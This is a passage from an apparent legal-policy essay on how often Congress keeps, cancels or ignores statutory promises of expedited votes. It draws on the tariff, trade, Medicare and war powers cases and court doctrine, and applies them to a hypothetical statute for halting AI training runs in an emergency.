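The resolution passed by 219 votes to 211, according to the roll call in the Congressional Record. Dan Newhouse, Brian Fitzpatrick and Jeff Hurd joined the three Republicans who had defeated the rule. Jared Golden of Maine was the only Democrat to vote no. Kiley accepted much of Mast's evidence but drew the opposite conclusion, that if Canada had cracked down on fentanyl, the reason for the emergency was gone.

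Kiley's position shows why the scheduled vote had some value of its own. The House was deciding whether an emergency still existed a year later, and a member could vote that it did not without condemning the original declaration or tariffs in general.

### The Senate, the veto and the Supreme Court

House special rules have no force in the Senate, which held the votes the statute promised. In April 2025 the Senate passed a resolution to end the Canada emergency by 51 votes to 48, with four Republicans joining the Democrats. It passed a similar one in October, according to the Cato Institute. By Neguse's count, the Senate had sent the House resolutions to end tariffs four times. The House suspensions applied to any joint resolution ending the listed emergencies, including those from the Senate, so the House could stop resolutions the Senate had passed from going any further.

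The Senate received H.J.Res. 72 on February 12 and referred it to its Finance Committee. Even if the Senate had passed it, Trump would almost certainly have vetoed it. With the same turnout, overriding a veto in the House would have taken 287 votes, 68 more than the resolution received. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The House Votes to Rein in Trump's Canada Tariffs* put the chance of an override at "between zero and nil". A month earlier, the House had failed to override vetoes of two bills that had passed by more than two-thirds.

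The 1976 law originally let Congress end an emergency by concurrent resolution, which does not go to the president. After *INS v. Chadha*, Congress had to use a joint resolution, which the president can veto. The votes that Republican leaders blocked therefore had little chance of ending the tariffs. The leaders most likely blocked them because they would have forced Republican members to choose publicly between the president and constituents who disliked the tariffs.

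The Supreme Court ended the tariff dispute before Congress could, holding in *Learning Resources v. Trump* on February 20, 2026, that IEEPA does not authorize a president to impose tariffs. The justices did not have to consider whether the House should have voted, and the ruling did not end the emergencies. The Congressional Record's *Continuation of the National Emergency with Respect to Trade Practices* (2026) shows that on March 25 the House received Trump's message continuing the trade-deficit emergency.

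### Were the suspensions justified?

Johnson said the February 2026 attempt would give the Supreme Court time to rule, The Washington Times (2026) reported. Nick Langworthy, who managed the rule for the Republicans, made the same case in the Congressional Record. He added that when Democrats ran the House, they had stopped the same deadlines without an end date to protect the Covid-19 emergency. He also defended the tariffs as a source of bargaining power in trade talks.

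The argument about the Court was reasonable in February 2026, when a ruling was months away at most. It is a much weaker justification for the earlier suspensions, because the Court did not hear the case until November 2025, eight months after H.Res. 211. The Court was also deciding a different question, namely what powers an emergency gives the president, while under section 202 Congress decides whether the emergency should continue.

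The comparison with the Democrats is fair. McGovern, who led the attack on the Republican suspensions, chaired the Rules Committee when it used a similar method in 2021. Langworthy's point about end dates is weaker, because the leaders had already extended the suspensions once and were trying to extend them again.

Critics said the House was evading the law. Massie accused Johnson of using special rules to avoid a statute "that requires Congress to vote". In *The House of Representatives Should Not Change Its Rules*, the National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes, objected to letting a House resolution declare that provisions of a federal law "shall not apply".

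This seems a weak legal argument about the 15-day and three-day deadlines, because Section 202 lets a chamber depart from them by recorded vote, and the vote on H.Res. 211 was recorded. The critics have a better case on the six-month reviews. That deadline is counted in months, so a rule about calendar days arguably left it in place, yet the House held no review of the Canada emergency when it reached six months in August 2025. But Congress had neglected the same duty under presidents of both parties.

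The complaint about accountability is stronger, because leaders never asked members to vote separately on whether to suspend the tariff votes. They attached the suspension to a funding bill, a budget, a set of crime and energy bills, and a bill on tasers.

### What it took to cancel the vote and to restore it

A bare majority was enough to cancel the promised vote. H.Res. 211 and H.Res. 707 would each have failed in a tie if one Republican had switched sides.

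Three defectors were enough to restore the vote only because the suspension had expired, so they just had to stop their leaders from renewing it on one evening. The September holdouts had made this possible by bargaining for a January expiration date. Under the original terms of H.Res. 707, the suspension would still have been in force in February, and the same three members would have had to get a repeal past the Rules Committee or succeed with a discharge petition.

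Defectors would have less time under the example statute. The tariff emergencies lasted long enough for a suspension to expire, for members to grow tired of it and for a deal to break down. An AI developer might finish the training run named in the certificate within weeks, and members who wanted the promised vote would have about a day to find enough defectors to stop a special rule cancelling that vote.

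## How often has Congress kept, cancelled or ignored such promises?

The House had cancelled promised votes before the tariff dispute, but Congress has also held many. There seems to be no full count of how often each happens. The closest is a Congressional Research Service memorandum from 2000, quoted in the agency's later survey of House procedures. It covered joint resolutions to approve or disapprove executive actions between 1989 and 1998. All 27 that became available for the House to consider reached the floor, but only two did so through the procedure in the statute. The House took up the other 25 under special rules, by suspending its rules or by unanimous consent.

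Claude Pepper, who chaired the Rules Committee, had told the House much the same in 1988. He called expedited procedures "unnecessary and usually a hindrance" and said the House set them aside or modified them more often than not. Pepper was not neutral, since his committee wrote the special rules that replaced them, but the count supports his view. The count also suggests that a statutory procedure can work without being used, if leaders who expect a vote anyway prefer to schedule it on their own terms.

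These figures don't show how often Congress holds promised votes today. The memorandum counted resolutions that had become available for the floor, so it probably omits any that a committee blocked, and its count ends before all of the cancellations described below. Reynolds identified 161 "majoritarian exceptions" that Congress created between 1969 and 2014, but these are procedures, not votes held. The cases in this section illustrate possible outcomes but can't establish how likely each one is.

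### The Colombia trade agreement

Under the Trade Act of 1974, a president who consults Congress while negotiating a trade agreement can expect a quick vote on the bill to carry it out. The House has 60 days of session and the Senate another 30, and neither may amend the bill. Congress has approved 17 trade agreements since 1979, all but one of them under this procedure, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Congressional Votes on Free Trade Agreements and Trade Promotion Authority* (2024). Some of the votes were very close, such as the House's 217 to 215 vote in 2005 for the agreement with Central America and the Dominican Republic.

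President George W. Bush relied on this record in April 2008, when Democrats controlled both chambers and their leaders did not want to vote on an agreement with Colombia. In *Remarks on the Colombia Free Trade Agreement* (2008), Bush said "by statute, Congress has 90 legislative days to complete action". He said that if he waited longer to send the bill, Congress might adjourn without voting on it. The Washington Times (2008) expected the period to end in late September, weeks before the presidential election.

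The Daily Herald reported that this was the first time a president had used fast track to try to force a vote over the objections of the party controlling Congress. The earlier trade votes had therefore not tested whether a House majority would hold a vote its leaders opposed.

The bill reached the House on April 8. Two days later, the House adopted H.Res. 1092 by 224 votes to 195, with six Republicans in favor and ten Democrats against, by The Washington Times' count. The one-sentence resolution provides that two paragraphs of the Trade Act "shall not apply" to the Colombia bill. The Congressional Research Service's *Trade Promotion Authority (TPA) and the Role of Congress in Trade Policy* (2015) explains that this removed the time limits for committees and the floor, and the special procedure for bringing the bill up. The bill was no longer guaranteed a decision, though the ban on amending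 it stayed in place.

In the debate, printed in the Congressional Record as *Relating to the Consideration of H.R. 5724, United States-Colombia Trade Promotion Agreement* (2008), Rules Committee chair Louise Slaughter pointed out that the Trade Act let the House suspend the procedure. The Ways and Means Committee Democrats quoted the Act's rulemaking proviso to defend the change. Slaughter also said the resolution would have no effect on the Senate. This was formally correct, but a bill that changes tariffs has to start in the House, so the Senate had no bill to pass.

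David Dreier, the senior Republican on the committee, answered that the administration had held nearly 450 meetings with Congress since the previous August and that Congress owed it a timely vote in return. Charles Rangel, the Democratic chair of the Ways and Means Committee, replied that the president had broken the bargain first by sending the bill without agreeing on it with the House. The statute required consultation, but it did not require the president to get the leaders' consent before sending a bill. Presidents had in practice waited for that consent, and the Democrats treated the practice as part of the bargain.

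In *The President's Radio Address* (2008), recorded a week after the cancellation, Bush accused Speaker Nancy Pelosi of blocking a vote "that Congress committed to" and predicted that a majority would approve the agreement on its merits. His prediction is plausible, since the same House had approved a similar agreement with Peru by 285 votes to 132 five months earlier. However, some members who voted for the Peru agreement objected to the murders of trade unionists in Colombia, and Democrats faced an election. The Los Angeles Times' *Colombia trade pact on hold* observed that the delay spared the party's presidential candidates a potentially embarrassing showdown.

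Bush also warned that the agreement would be dead if Pelosi did not relent, but the Obama administration sent it back to Congress in October 2011, when Republicans controlled the House. The House Rules Committee's *H.R. 3078–United States-Colombia Trade Promotion Agreement Implementation Act* (2011) records that the House adopted a special rule by 281 votes to 128 on October 11. The next day, the agreement passed the House by 262 to 167 and the Senate by 66 to 33. The cancellation had delayed approval by three and a half years. Once the leaders of both chambers wanted a vote, Congress needed only a few days of the 90 that the statute allowed.

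### The Medicare trigger

Three months after the Colombia vote, the same House cancelled a second promise, known as the Medicare trigger. Congress had created it in 2003, when it expanded Medicare, the federal health program for older Americans, and worried about the cost. The program's trustees had to issue a warning if, two years in a row, they projected that general tax revenue would soon cover more than 45% of Medicare's spending. The president then had to propose legislation in response, and Congress had to consider it on a fast track.

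The House procedure was weaker than the one for trade. InsuranceNewsNet's *Congressional Research Service Report* (2021), a reprint of the agency's work on the trigger, describes the steps. Committees had until June 30 to report a bill. If the House had not voted by July 30 on a bill that would bring funding back under the limit, members had to wait at least another 30 days before they could move to take such a bill out of committee. That motion needed the support of a fifth of the House to get a vote.

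The trustees issued their first warning in 2007, and Bush sent a proposal in February 2008. On July 24, six days before the deadline, the House adopted H.Res. 1368, which switched off the procedure for the rest of that Congress. KFF Health News' *House Approves Delay of Medicare ‘Trigger’ Measure* gives the vote as 231 to 184. Glendinning (2008) reported in American Medical News that the decision delayed efforts to change how Medicare pays for quality and to limit malpractice suits. In January 2009, the new House passed its opening rules resolution, H.Res. 5, by 242 to 181, which switched off the procedure for another two years. Members could not vote on the Medicare provision separately from the rest of the rules.

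Republicans won the House in 2010 and did not renew the suspension. The Congressional Research Service's *Medicare Trigger* (2012) notes that the trigger then went back into effect in the House. Even so, the trustees issued 11 warnings between 2007 and 2021, and only the first led to a presidential proposal, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Medicare Trigger* (2022). Congress enacted nothing in response to any of the warnings.

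Presidents of both parties doubted that Congress could require them to send a bill. The Constitution tells presidents to recommend measures they judge "necessary and expedient", and the executive branch reads this as leaving the choice to the president. Bush raised that objection when he signed the 2003 law but sent a bill anyway. The Obama administration treated the requirement as advisory. The Congressional Research Service thought a court would probably reject the executive branch's reading as long as Congress did not dictate the proposal's contents.

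The procedure remains in the current House Manual. In theory, House committees still have to report a bill after a warning even if the president sends nothing, but that requirement has not produced a law either. The trigger's later history is a problem for the example statute, which also depends on someone outside Congress to start the process. If the designated official never certifies an emergency, no expedited vote is triggered, so opponents of a halt don't need to cancel one.

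### Yemen in 2018

In 2018, a Republican House used special rules to protect a Republican president from votes on war. Ro Khanna, a Democrat, had introduced H.Con.Res. 138, a concurrent resolution to end American involvement in the Saudi-led war in Yemen. Section 7 of the War Powers Resolution gives such resolutions an expedited procedure.

On November 14, the House adopted H.Res. 1142 by 201 votes to 187. It was mainly a rule for a bill to take gray wolves off the endangered species list, but it also provided that section 7 would not apply to Khanna's resolution. Khanna's allies could still have introduced a new resolution, so on December 12 the House removed the expedited procedure from any concurrent resolution on Yemen for the rest of that Congress. It did this in the rule for that year's farm bill, H.Res. 1176, which passed by 206 votes to 203.

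Five Democrats voted for the December rule, including Collin Peterson, the party's senior member on the Agriculture Committee. If they had voted no, it would have failed by 201 to 208. They presumably wanted the farm bill, and this is the clearest example of how attaching a cancellation to popular business can win votes from the other party. No Democrats voted for the Republican leaders' rule on tariffs in February 2026, and it failed.

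On December 13, the day after the House blocked its own vote, the Senate voted 56 to 41 to pass a joint resolution ending support for the war. The House never took up that measure. The suspension lasted only until the new Congress in January 2019, when Democrats took over the House. Both chambers then passed a Yemen resolution, the Senate by 54 to 46 in March and the House by 247 to 175 in April. President Trump vetoed it.

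### Deadlines that pass without a vote

A chamber can ignore a deadline that nobody can enforce, so it has no reason to cancel it. The Congressional Budget Act of 1974 tells Congress to finish its annual budget resolution, which sets overall limits on taxes and spending, by April 15. From 2004 to 2025, Congress never met that deadline for the coming fiscal year, and in some years it adopted no budget resolution. In April 2025, the House adopted a resolution for a fiscal year that was already half over, under the same rule that suspended votes on one of the tariff emergencies.

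Congress also has a poor record on spending bills. It is supposed to enact the regular ones before the fiscal year starts on October 1, but between fiscal years 1977 and 2025 it enacted all of them on time only four times, most recently for 1997. It usually passes temporary funding instead, and sometimes parts of the government shut down. Missing the April deadline for a budget resolution has milder consequences, because the Budget Act lets the House take up spending bills without one after May 15.

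Congress still uses parts of the Budget Act. Democratic and Republican majorities have both passed major tax and health bills through budget reconciliation, a process the Act created, because its limits on debate prevent a filibuster. They tend to ignore the Act's calendar when it doesn't help them pass something.

The law that approved US membership of the World Trade Organization led to a similar pattern on a smaller scale. It lets Congress vote on withdrawal every five years. The House rejected withdrawal by 363 votes to 56 in June 2000 and by 338 to 86 in June 2005, both times after adopting a special rule for the debate. Members introduced two more withdrawal resolutions in the 2019–2020 Congress, but the Congressional Research Service found that neither came to a vote.

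### The California emission waivers

A majority can also stretch an expedited procedure to cover measures it was not meant for. The Congressional Review Act of 1996 lets Congress overturn a federal agency's rule by joint resolution. In the Senate, opponents cannot filibuster the resolution if it concerns a rule and the Senate acts within a limited period.

In early 2025, the Environmental Protection Agency sent Congress three waivers it had granted to California under President Biden. The waivers let the state enforce stricter emission standards than the federal ones, including a plan to end sales of new gasoline-only cars by 2035. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, had concluded in 2023 that such a waiver was not a rule under the Act, and it repeated this in March 2025. The Senate parliamentarian, who advises the presiding officer on procedure, reportedly agreed.

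The Republican majority went ahead anyway. On May 21, it set a precedent by majority vote that the fast track covers actions an agency has submitted as rules. The next day, the Senate overturned the waiver for cars by 51 votes to 44 and the two for trucks by 51 to 45 and 49 to 46. None of these majorities could have ended a filibuster. Trump signed all three resolutions in June.

Majority Leader John Thune argued that the agency had submitted the waivers as rules and that the Senate, not the auditor, should decide what happened next. The Senate does have the final say over its own procedure. But under the precedent, an agency can make a decision eligible for an expedited vote by labeling it a rule. This lets a president and a narrow Senate majority avoid the filibuster on measures that Congress did not clearly make eligible in 1996.

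The example statute could be stretched in the same way. An official might certify an ordinary commercial dispute as an AI emergency, and a majority that wanted to stop one company's training run could accept the certificate and pass the halt with 51 votes. Senators who agreed to limit debate in a real emergency would have given up their filibuster in a case they did not intend.

### Votes that Congress held

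The Republican-controlled House kept the promise of a vote on July 23, 2026, even though the vote embarrassed the president's own party. It voted 214 to 208 to direct Trump to end the war with Iran, according to CBS News' *House again rebukes Trump on Iran, approving resolution to limit war powers* (2026). Republicans Tom Barrett, Warren Davidson, Brian Fitzpatrick and Thomas Massie joined the Democrats. The measure was a concurrent resolution, like Khanna's in 2018. According to the House Manual, the part of the War Powers Resolution that covers such measures should be considered in light of *INS v. Chadha*, so the resolution probably could not have bound the president even if the Senate had agreed to it.

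Democrats had been forcing such votes for weeks. In early June, Green's *Democrats exercise a House floor power grab amid small margins* (2026) reported that they were set to force three in one week against a "razor-slim" Republican majority. The House voted on one of these, Rashida Tlaib's resolution to constrain Trump in Lebanon, on June 4 and rejected it. CBS News' *House blocks Rep. Rashida Tlaib's war powers resolution on Lebanon* (2026) reported that Democratic leaders opposed it because they preferred a newer version that Tlaib had introduced the day before.

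The Senate has also held votes of this kind on Iran. In June 2025, after American strikes on Iranian nuclear sites, Tim Kaine forced a vote on taking a war powers resolution out of committee. The motion failed 47 to 53, so the Senate never voted on the resolution itself, but every senator had to take a public position on whether to bring it up.

Whether a member can force a vote on an arms sale depends more on the chamber. In the Senate, the sponsor of a resolution to block a sale can force a vote once a committee has had up to 10 days to act. In the House, the Foreign Affairs Committee can stop the resolution by doing nothing. *How Congress Can Use Privileged Legislation to Reassert its Foreign Policy Role* (2026), a guide from the progressive advocacy group We Build Progress, gives the example of Bernie Sanders, who used the Senate procedure in July 2025 to force a vote on blocking the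 sale of $675.7 million of weapons to Israel. The Senate rejected that resolution too.

The Congressional Review Act has produced the most laws of any of these procedures. Before 2025, 20 disapprovals had taken effect: one in 2001, 16 in 2017 and 2018, and three in 2021. In each of those years, one party held both chambers and the presidency and was undoing rules mostly from the other party's last administration. These votes are weak evidence that Congress keeps promises it dislikes, because the majority wanted every disapproval. The Act has no fast track for the House, where leaders bring up disapprovals by special rule when they choose.

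The Senate votes of 2023 and 2024 are better evidence, because Republicans used the Act to force votes on President Biden's rules while Democrats held the Senate. In March 2023, for example, the Senate voted 53 to 43 to overturn a rule on which rivers and wetlands federal law protects. The Democratic leadership allowed this vote and lost it, though Biden later vetoed the resolution.

### What separates the kept votes from the cancelled ones

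| Promised vote | What happened | Date | Vote | Party controlling the chamber |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WTO withdrawal | House held the vote | June 21, 2000 | 56–363 | Republican |
| WTO withdrawal | House held the vote | June 9, 2005 | 86–338 | Republican |
| Colombia trade agreement | House removed the deadlines, H.Res. 1092 | April 10, 2008 | 224–195 | Democratic |
| Medicare funding bill | House suspended the procedure, H.Res. 1368 | July 24, 2008 | 231–184 | Democratic |
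| Medicare funding bills | House suspended the procedure, H.Res. 5 | January 6, 2009 | 242–181 | Democratic |
| Yemen | House removed the fast track, H.Res. 1142 | November 14, 2018 | 201–187 | Republican |
| Yemen | House removed the fast track, H.Res. 1176 | December 12, 2018 | 206–203 | Republican |
| California waiver for cars | Senate extended the fast track and passed H.J.Res. 88 | May 22, 2025 | 51–44 | Republican |
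| Iran | House held the vote, H.Con.Res. 89 | July 23, 2026 | 214–208 | Republican |

All the cancellations happened in the House, which fits the difference in the two chambers' rules. The Congressional Research Service describes expedited procedures as "arguably more permanent and binding" in the Senate. But the 2025 precedent on emission waivers, in which a Senate majority overrode expert advice, is a reason not to rely too heavily on that difference.

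In the House, whether a promised vote is held depends partly on whether the leaders want it, but not on whether the president belongs to their party. Democrats cancelled votes that a Republican president had asked for, and Republicans cancelled votes that their own president wanted to avoid. The leaders' wishes cannot be the whole explanation, because House Republican leaders had every reason to avoid the vote on Iran but did not cancel it.

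Fear of embarrassment seems to explain why Congress cancels promised votes better than fear of losing does. In 2008, House Democrats could probably have voted down Bush's Medicare bill, but some would have had to oppose a plan to control Medicare's costs shortly before an election. The House could safely hold the votes on leaving the World Trade Organization because large majorities agreed on the answer. This explanation is hard to test, because observers often judge that a vote would have been embarrassing partly from its cancellation, and nobody has measured embarrassment separately.

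The size of the majority is easier to check. In 2008, Democratic leaders lost ten of their own members on Colombia and still won by 29 votes. In 2026, a rule to cancel the Iran vote would have failed if the four Republicans who voted for the resolution had also opposed the rule and everyone else had voted the same way. But a small majority does not guarantee that a vote will take place, as the tariff suspensions of 2025 showed.

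The votes Congress did hold probably make it look more reliable than it is. Before 2008, presidents generally sent trade agreements to Congress only after its leaders had agreed to take them up, so almost every promised vote took place. When a president first tried to force a vote on an unwilling majority, over the Colombia agreement, the House cancelled the vote within two days. An AI emergency vote would be more like the Colombia case than the earlier trade votes if the official certified an emergency that House leaders did not want to deal with.

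## Would a court enforce the promise?

A member who was denied a promised vote could ask a federal court to order the House to hold it. Two lines of cases bear on such a lawsuit, one on whether an earlier statute can limit a later legislature and the other on when judges will review how a chamber makes, applies or changes its own rules. The example statute falls under both, because Congress would enact it as a statute but its voting procedures would count as rules of each chamber. The two lines need separate treatment because a ruling that one statute cannot bind the next does not settle how a judge should treat a House resolution.

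### The maxim that one legislature cannot bind another

The maxim that one legislature cannot bind its successors is older than Congress. In 1495, the English Parliament promised that nobody who had served the king actually on the throne would later be condemned for it as a traitor, even by act of Parliament. In his 1622 history of Henry VII, which Posner and Vermeule cite, Francis Bacon argued that one Parliament could not "bind or frustrate" a future one in this way. William Blackstone, whose *Commentaries* of the 1760s taught English law to many early American lawyers, agreed, reasoning that Parliament was sovereign and that an earlier Parliament could not be its superior.

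American judges have repeated the maxim ever since, but they have used it to decide fewer cases than the repetition suggests. In *Fletcher v. Peck* (1810), the side relying on it lost. Georgia's legislature had sold about 35 million acres to land companies in 1795, and many of the legislators who voted for the sale had been promised shares. The next legislature repealed the sale. Chief Justice John Marshall accepted that one legislature "cannot abridge the powers of a succeeding legislature" when it passes general laws, but he held that Georgia could not take back land that it had sold and that innocent buyers had since bought.

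The maxim mattered more in the U.S. Supreme Court's *Newton v. Commissioners*, decided in its 1879 term. An Ohio law of 1846 provided that a county seat would be "permanently established" at the town of Canfield once its citizens met conditions that included contributing land and money for public buildings. In 1874, the legislature authorized moving the seat to Youngstown. Canfield residents argued that the 1846 law was a contract, and Justice Swayne treated that claim as the only question before the Court. The Court ruled against the residents, holding that a legislature could not bargain away its successors' power over where to put a county seat. It also gave a narrower reason, that "permanently" did not mean forever, so the state had kept any promise it had made.

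Congress used an even stronger word in 1890, when it "perpetually dedicated" land in Washington, D.C., as Rock Creek Park. A later Congress allowed a fire station there, and neighboring landowners sued. They had paid special assessments because the park was supposed to raise the value of their land. A lower court held that the dedication and those payments gave them a right to keep the park as it was, but the U.S. Supreme Court rejected the claim in *Reichelderfer v. Quinn* (1932). The justices repeated the maxim, but they decided the case mainly by reading the 1890 law as giving the neighbors no property right. Posner and Vermeule think the Court used "aggressive statutory interpretation" to avoid the question of entrenchment.

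### A statute about how to pass later statutes

Of these cases, only the U.S. Supreme Court's *Manigault v. Springs* (1905) concerned a law about how a legislature passes other laws, so it is the most useful for assessing a promised vote.

Under a general South Carolina statute, neither house was to consider a bill granting private privileges unless the people who wanted it had filed a petition, given 60 days' notice to everyone affected and advertised in the county's leading newspaper. In 1903, the legislature authorized several named men to dam Kinloch Creek. A rice planter named Manigault, who used the creek to reach his land, objected that the legislature had skipped the notice procedure. He also had an 1898 contract in which the same men agreed to remove an earlier dam and leave the creek open.

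The Court rejected both arguments. It held that an agreement between private parties cannot stop a legislature from acting for the public good. It also held that a notice statute like this one could be "repealed, amended, or disregarded" by the legislature that enacted it and did not bind any later one. The dam law was valid even though nobody had given the required notice.

The Court did decide this point on the maxim, though in only one paragraph and without citing precedent. Its most important word is "disregarded," because South Carolina's legislature had not repealed the notice statute or announced an exception. It had passed another law without following the statute's steps, and the Court said that even the legislature that wrote those steps could have done so. Speaker Randall had taken a stricter view in 1877, when he held House members to a procedural law that the same House had passed.

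The notice statute still gave legislators a reason to refuse a bill. The Court observed that they could answer a petition for a private privilege by pointing out that the petitioner had not given notice. But Manigault could not use the statute to overturn an act that had already passed.

Under the example statute, *Manigault* would directly cover a Congress that skipped the official's certificate and passed an AI halt anyway, because South Carolina had also passed a complete new law through both houses. A special rule cancelling a vote on a halt would come from the House alone. For a vote that never takes place, a judge would have to extend the case's reasoning or rely on the cases about chamber rules.

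### When an earlier statute conflicts with a later one

Courts apply the last-in-time rule only after looking for a reading that lets both statutes operate, as Posner and Vermeule explain. In *Chae Chan Ping v. United States* (1889), the Supreme Court upheld a law barring Chinese laborers from returning to the country despite earlier treaties, and stated the rule as "the last expression of the sovereign will must control".

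Congress has sometimes tried to make implied repeal harder by requiring a later law to state expressly that it overrides an earlier one. Under such a clause, a later Congress could change the AI procedure without extra votes, but it would have to do so explicitly.

The Supreme Court considered one of these clauses in *Lockhart v. United States* (2005). James Lockhart had defaulted on student loans, and the government was withholding part of his Social Security benefits to collect the debt. The Social Security Act protects benefits from creditors and provides that no other law may change this protection except by referring to it expressly. A 1996 law had made the required reference, so the Court ruled for the government without deciding whether the clause was binding. Justice Antonin Scalia wrote separately that the clause was not binding. In his view, a later law that plainly conflicts with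 an earlier one prevails whether or not Congress uses the required "magical password".

A majority came close to the same position in *Dorsey v. United States* (2012). Congress had reduced mandatory sentences for crack cocaine in 2010 without specifying whether the change covered people who had committed their crimes earlier but had not yet been sentenced. An 1871 statute preserves old penalties unless the new law "expressly" provides otherwise. The Court voted five to four to apply the lighter sentences anyway, finding that Congress had clearly implied them. It reasoned that an earlier Congress cannot prevent a later one from changing the law by implication.

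An express-repeal clause in the example statute would therefore advise judges on how to read later laws. It might stop a court from finding that a vaguely worded spending bill had accidentally abolished the AI procedure, but it would not protect the procedure from a later law that clearly contradicted it.

### Why contracts are different

A government that breaks a contract may have to pay damages, so an earlier legislature's choices can cost a later one money. *United States v. Winstar* (1996) grew out of the savings and loan crisis of the 1980s. Federal regulators lacked the money to close every failing savings bank, so they persuaded healthier ones to take some over. In return, the regulators let the buyers count an accounting asset called "supervisory goodwill" toward the capital they had to hold. Congress largely ended this treatment in 1989, which left many buyers short of the required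 capital.

The Supreme Court held that the government had broken its contracts and owed damages. In the lead opinion, Justice David Souter discussed Blackstone and the maxim at length but found no conflict with them, because Congress remained free to change the banking rules and the contracts only determined who would bear the cost if it did. Posner and Vermeule seem mistaken in describing *Winstar* as a case about the Constitution's Contracts Clause, since that clause restricts only the states and the banks won under ordinary contract law.

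The Contracts Clause can invalidate a state's repeal of a promise, not just shift the costs of the repeal. In *United States Trust Co. v. New Jersey* (1977), the Supreme Court struck down the repeal of a promise to bondholders that limited the Port Authority of New York and New Jersey's spending on rail. The state had made the promise to attract lenders, and investors had bought the bonds while it was in force.

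Supporters of the example statute would have trouble using either approach. Nobody pays Congress for a promised vote, and members who supported the statute because of that promise did not make a contract by voting for it. The people of Canfield lost even though they had given something in exchange for their county seat.

### When judges review a chamber's rules

The leading case on chamber rules, *United States v. Ballin* (1892), arose from the quorum dispute that Speaker Reed set off in 1890. Importers challenged a tariff law on worsted cloth. The House had passed it by 138 votes to 3, with 189 members not voting, and the Speaker had reached a quorum by counting members who were present but silent. The Supreme Court upheld the law and set limits on chamber rules, which Judge James Graves quotes in *Texas v. Bondi* (2025). A chamber may not "ignore constitutional restraints or violate fundamental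 rights", and a rule must have a reasonable relation to its purpose. Within those limits, the power to make rules is "absolute and beyond the challenge of any other body or tribunal".

The Constitution does not require either chamber to vote on a proposal by a certain day, so cancelling the AI vote would not cross the first limit. There is probably no fundamental right to a vote in Congress on a particular measure either. The reasonable-relation test is vaguer, but a House that wants to control its own timetable could probably meet it.

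Judges have been more willing to step in when a chamber's rules affect someone outside it. In *United States v. Smith* (1932), the Senate had confirmed George Otis Smith to the Federal Power Commission and tried to reconsider after he took office. Because the result affected someone who was not a senator, the Supreme Court interpreted the Senate's rules itself and let Smith keep the job.

In *Yellin v. United States* (1963), the Supreme Court reversed a criminal conviction, by five votes to four, because the House Committee on Un-American Activities had not followed its own rule. Edward Yellin had been convicted of contempt of Congress for refusing to answer the committee's questions. The rule required the committee to consider questioning a witness in private if a public hearing might unjustly harm the witness's reputation. Yellin's lawyer asked for a private session, but a staff member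 turned him down without the committee considering the request.

The Court could protect Yellin by overturning his conviction, but a member who loses a promised vote has no conviction to overturn. The member also belongs to the body that changed the rule and had a vote on the change.

The case closest to the example statute is *Metzenbaum v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission*, which the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C. (the D.C. Circuit) decided in 1982. A 1976 law on a pipeline for Alaskan natural gas set out an expedited procedure for Congress to waive other laws for the project. After Congress approved a waiver in 1981, opponents including Senator Howard Metzenbaum argued that the House had not followed that procedure. The court refused to decide whether they were right. It held that the dispute was not justiciable, even though the procedure was in a statute, because of the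 Rules of Proceedings Clause and the law's own rulemaking proviso.

### Did the bill really pass?

Courts are also reluctant to examine how Congress passed a law. In *Marshall Field & Co. v. Clark* (1892), importers tried to show from congressional records that a section of a tariff bill had disappeared between the final vote and the president's signature. The Supreme Court would not consider the evidence. Under the enrolled-bill rule, the signatures of the two chambers' presiding officers are conclusive proof that Congress passed the text the president received.

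The limits of the *Marshall Field* rule are uncertain. In *United States v. Munoz-Flores* (1990), the Court held that it could review whether a law violated the constitutional requirement that revenue bills start in the House. It said in a footnote that *Marshall Field* does not apply where "a constitutional provision is implicated". The D.C. Circuit gave this footnote little weight in 2007, when it refused to hear a claim that the House and Senate had passed different versions of a bill.

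In *NLRB v. Noel Canning* (2014), the Supreme Court similarly deferred to a chamber's account of its own work. In January 2012, President Obama appointed three members of the National Labor Relations Board without Senate confirmation, on the theory that the Senate was in recess. The Senate was holding brief sessions every few days at which it planned to do no business. A bottling company that had lost a case before the board challenged the appointments. The Court held that the Senate was in session when it said it was, as long as its own rules let it do business, so the appointments were invalid.

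This deference would help a House majority that stopped the count of days under the example statute. Kiley called stopping the count a fiction in the tariff debate, but a court that accepts a chamber's word on whether it is in session seems unlikely to reject the chamber's method of counting days toward a committee deadline.

The strongest recent example of a court refusing to defer is a case about proxy voting. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the House let absent members authorize colleagues to vote for them. In December 2022, it passed a $1.7 trillion spending bill with 205 members voting in person and 226 by proxy. Texas sued to block part of the resulting law, the Pregnant Workers Fairness Act. The Constitution's Quorum Clause requires a majority of each chamber to do business, and Texas argued that this majority must be physically present.

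In August 2025, Graves wrote the opinion for a panel of the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi. He held that the enrolled-bill rule did not bar the lawsuit, because everyone agreed on how many members had been in the room and disagreed only about what the Constitution meant. Other appeals courts had used the rule to dismiss quorum claims, but Graves thought those claims had depended on disputed facts. Texas still lost, because the panel found that the Constitution does not require physical presence. Graves noted that the Senate has long passed measures by unanimous consent with few senators in the chamber.

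In January, the Fifth Circuit vacated that opinion so that all its active judges could rehear the case (*Texas v. Bondi*, 2026). They ruled for Texas on November 20 by nine votes to eight, according to Raymond's Reuters report, *US House unconstitutionally passed spending bill in 2022, court rules* (2026). Judge Cory Wilson wrote that the Quorum Clause's limits "cannot be circumvented by congressional fiat". The court's remedy only barred federal agencies from enforcing the pregnant workers law against Texas. Graves, now in dissent, asked why the remedy should cover just "one small sliver" of the bill if the House had passed all of it unconstitutionally.

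Kevin McCarthy, then the Republican leader, and other House members had challenged the same proxy rule by suing Speaker Pelosi in 2020. The D.C. Circuit dismissed the case in 2021 under the Speech or Debate Clause, which protects members of Congress and their aides from lawsuits over legislative acts. Texas avoided that obstacle by suing the agencies that enforced the law.

### State legislatures that broke their own procedural laws

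State courts have faced the *Manigault* question more often, and several have reached the same result. A Wisconsin statute required the legislature to send bills creating state debt to a special committee before passing them. In *State ex rel. La Follette v. Stitt* (1983), the Wisconsin Supreme Court declined to decide whether legislators had complied with that statute. The court said it would review compliance with the state constitution, but not with procedural rules the legislature had set for itself, even in a statute.

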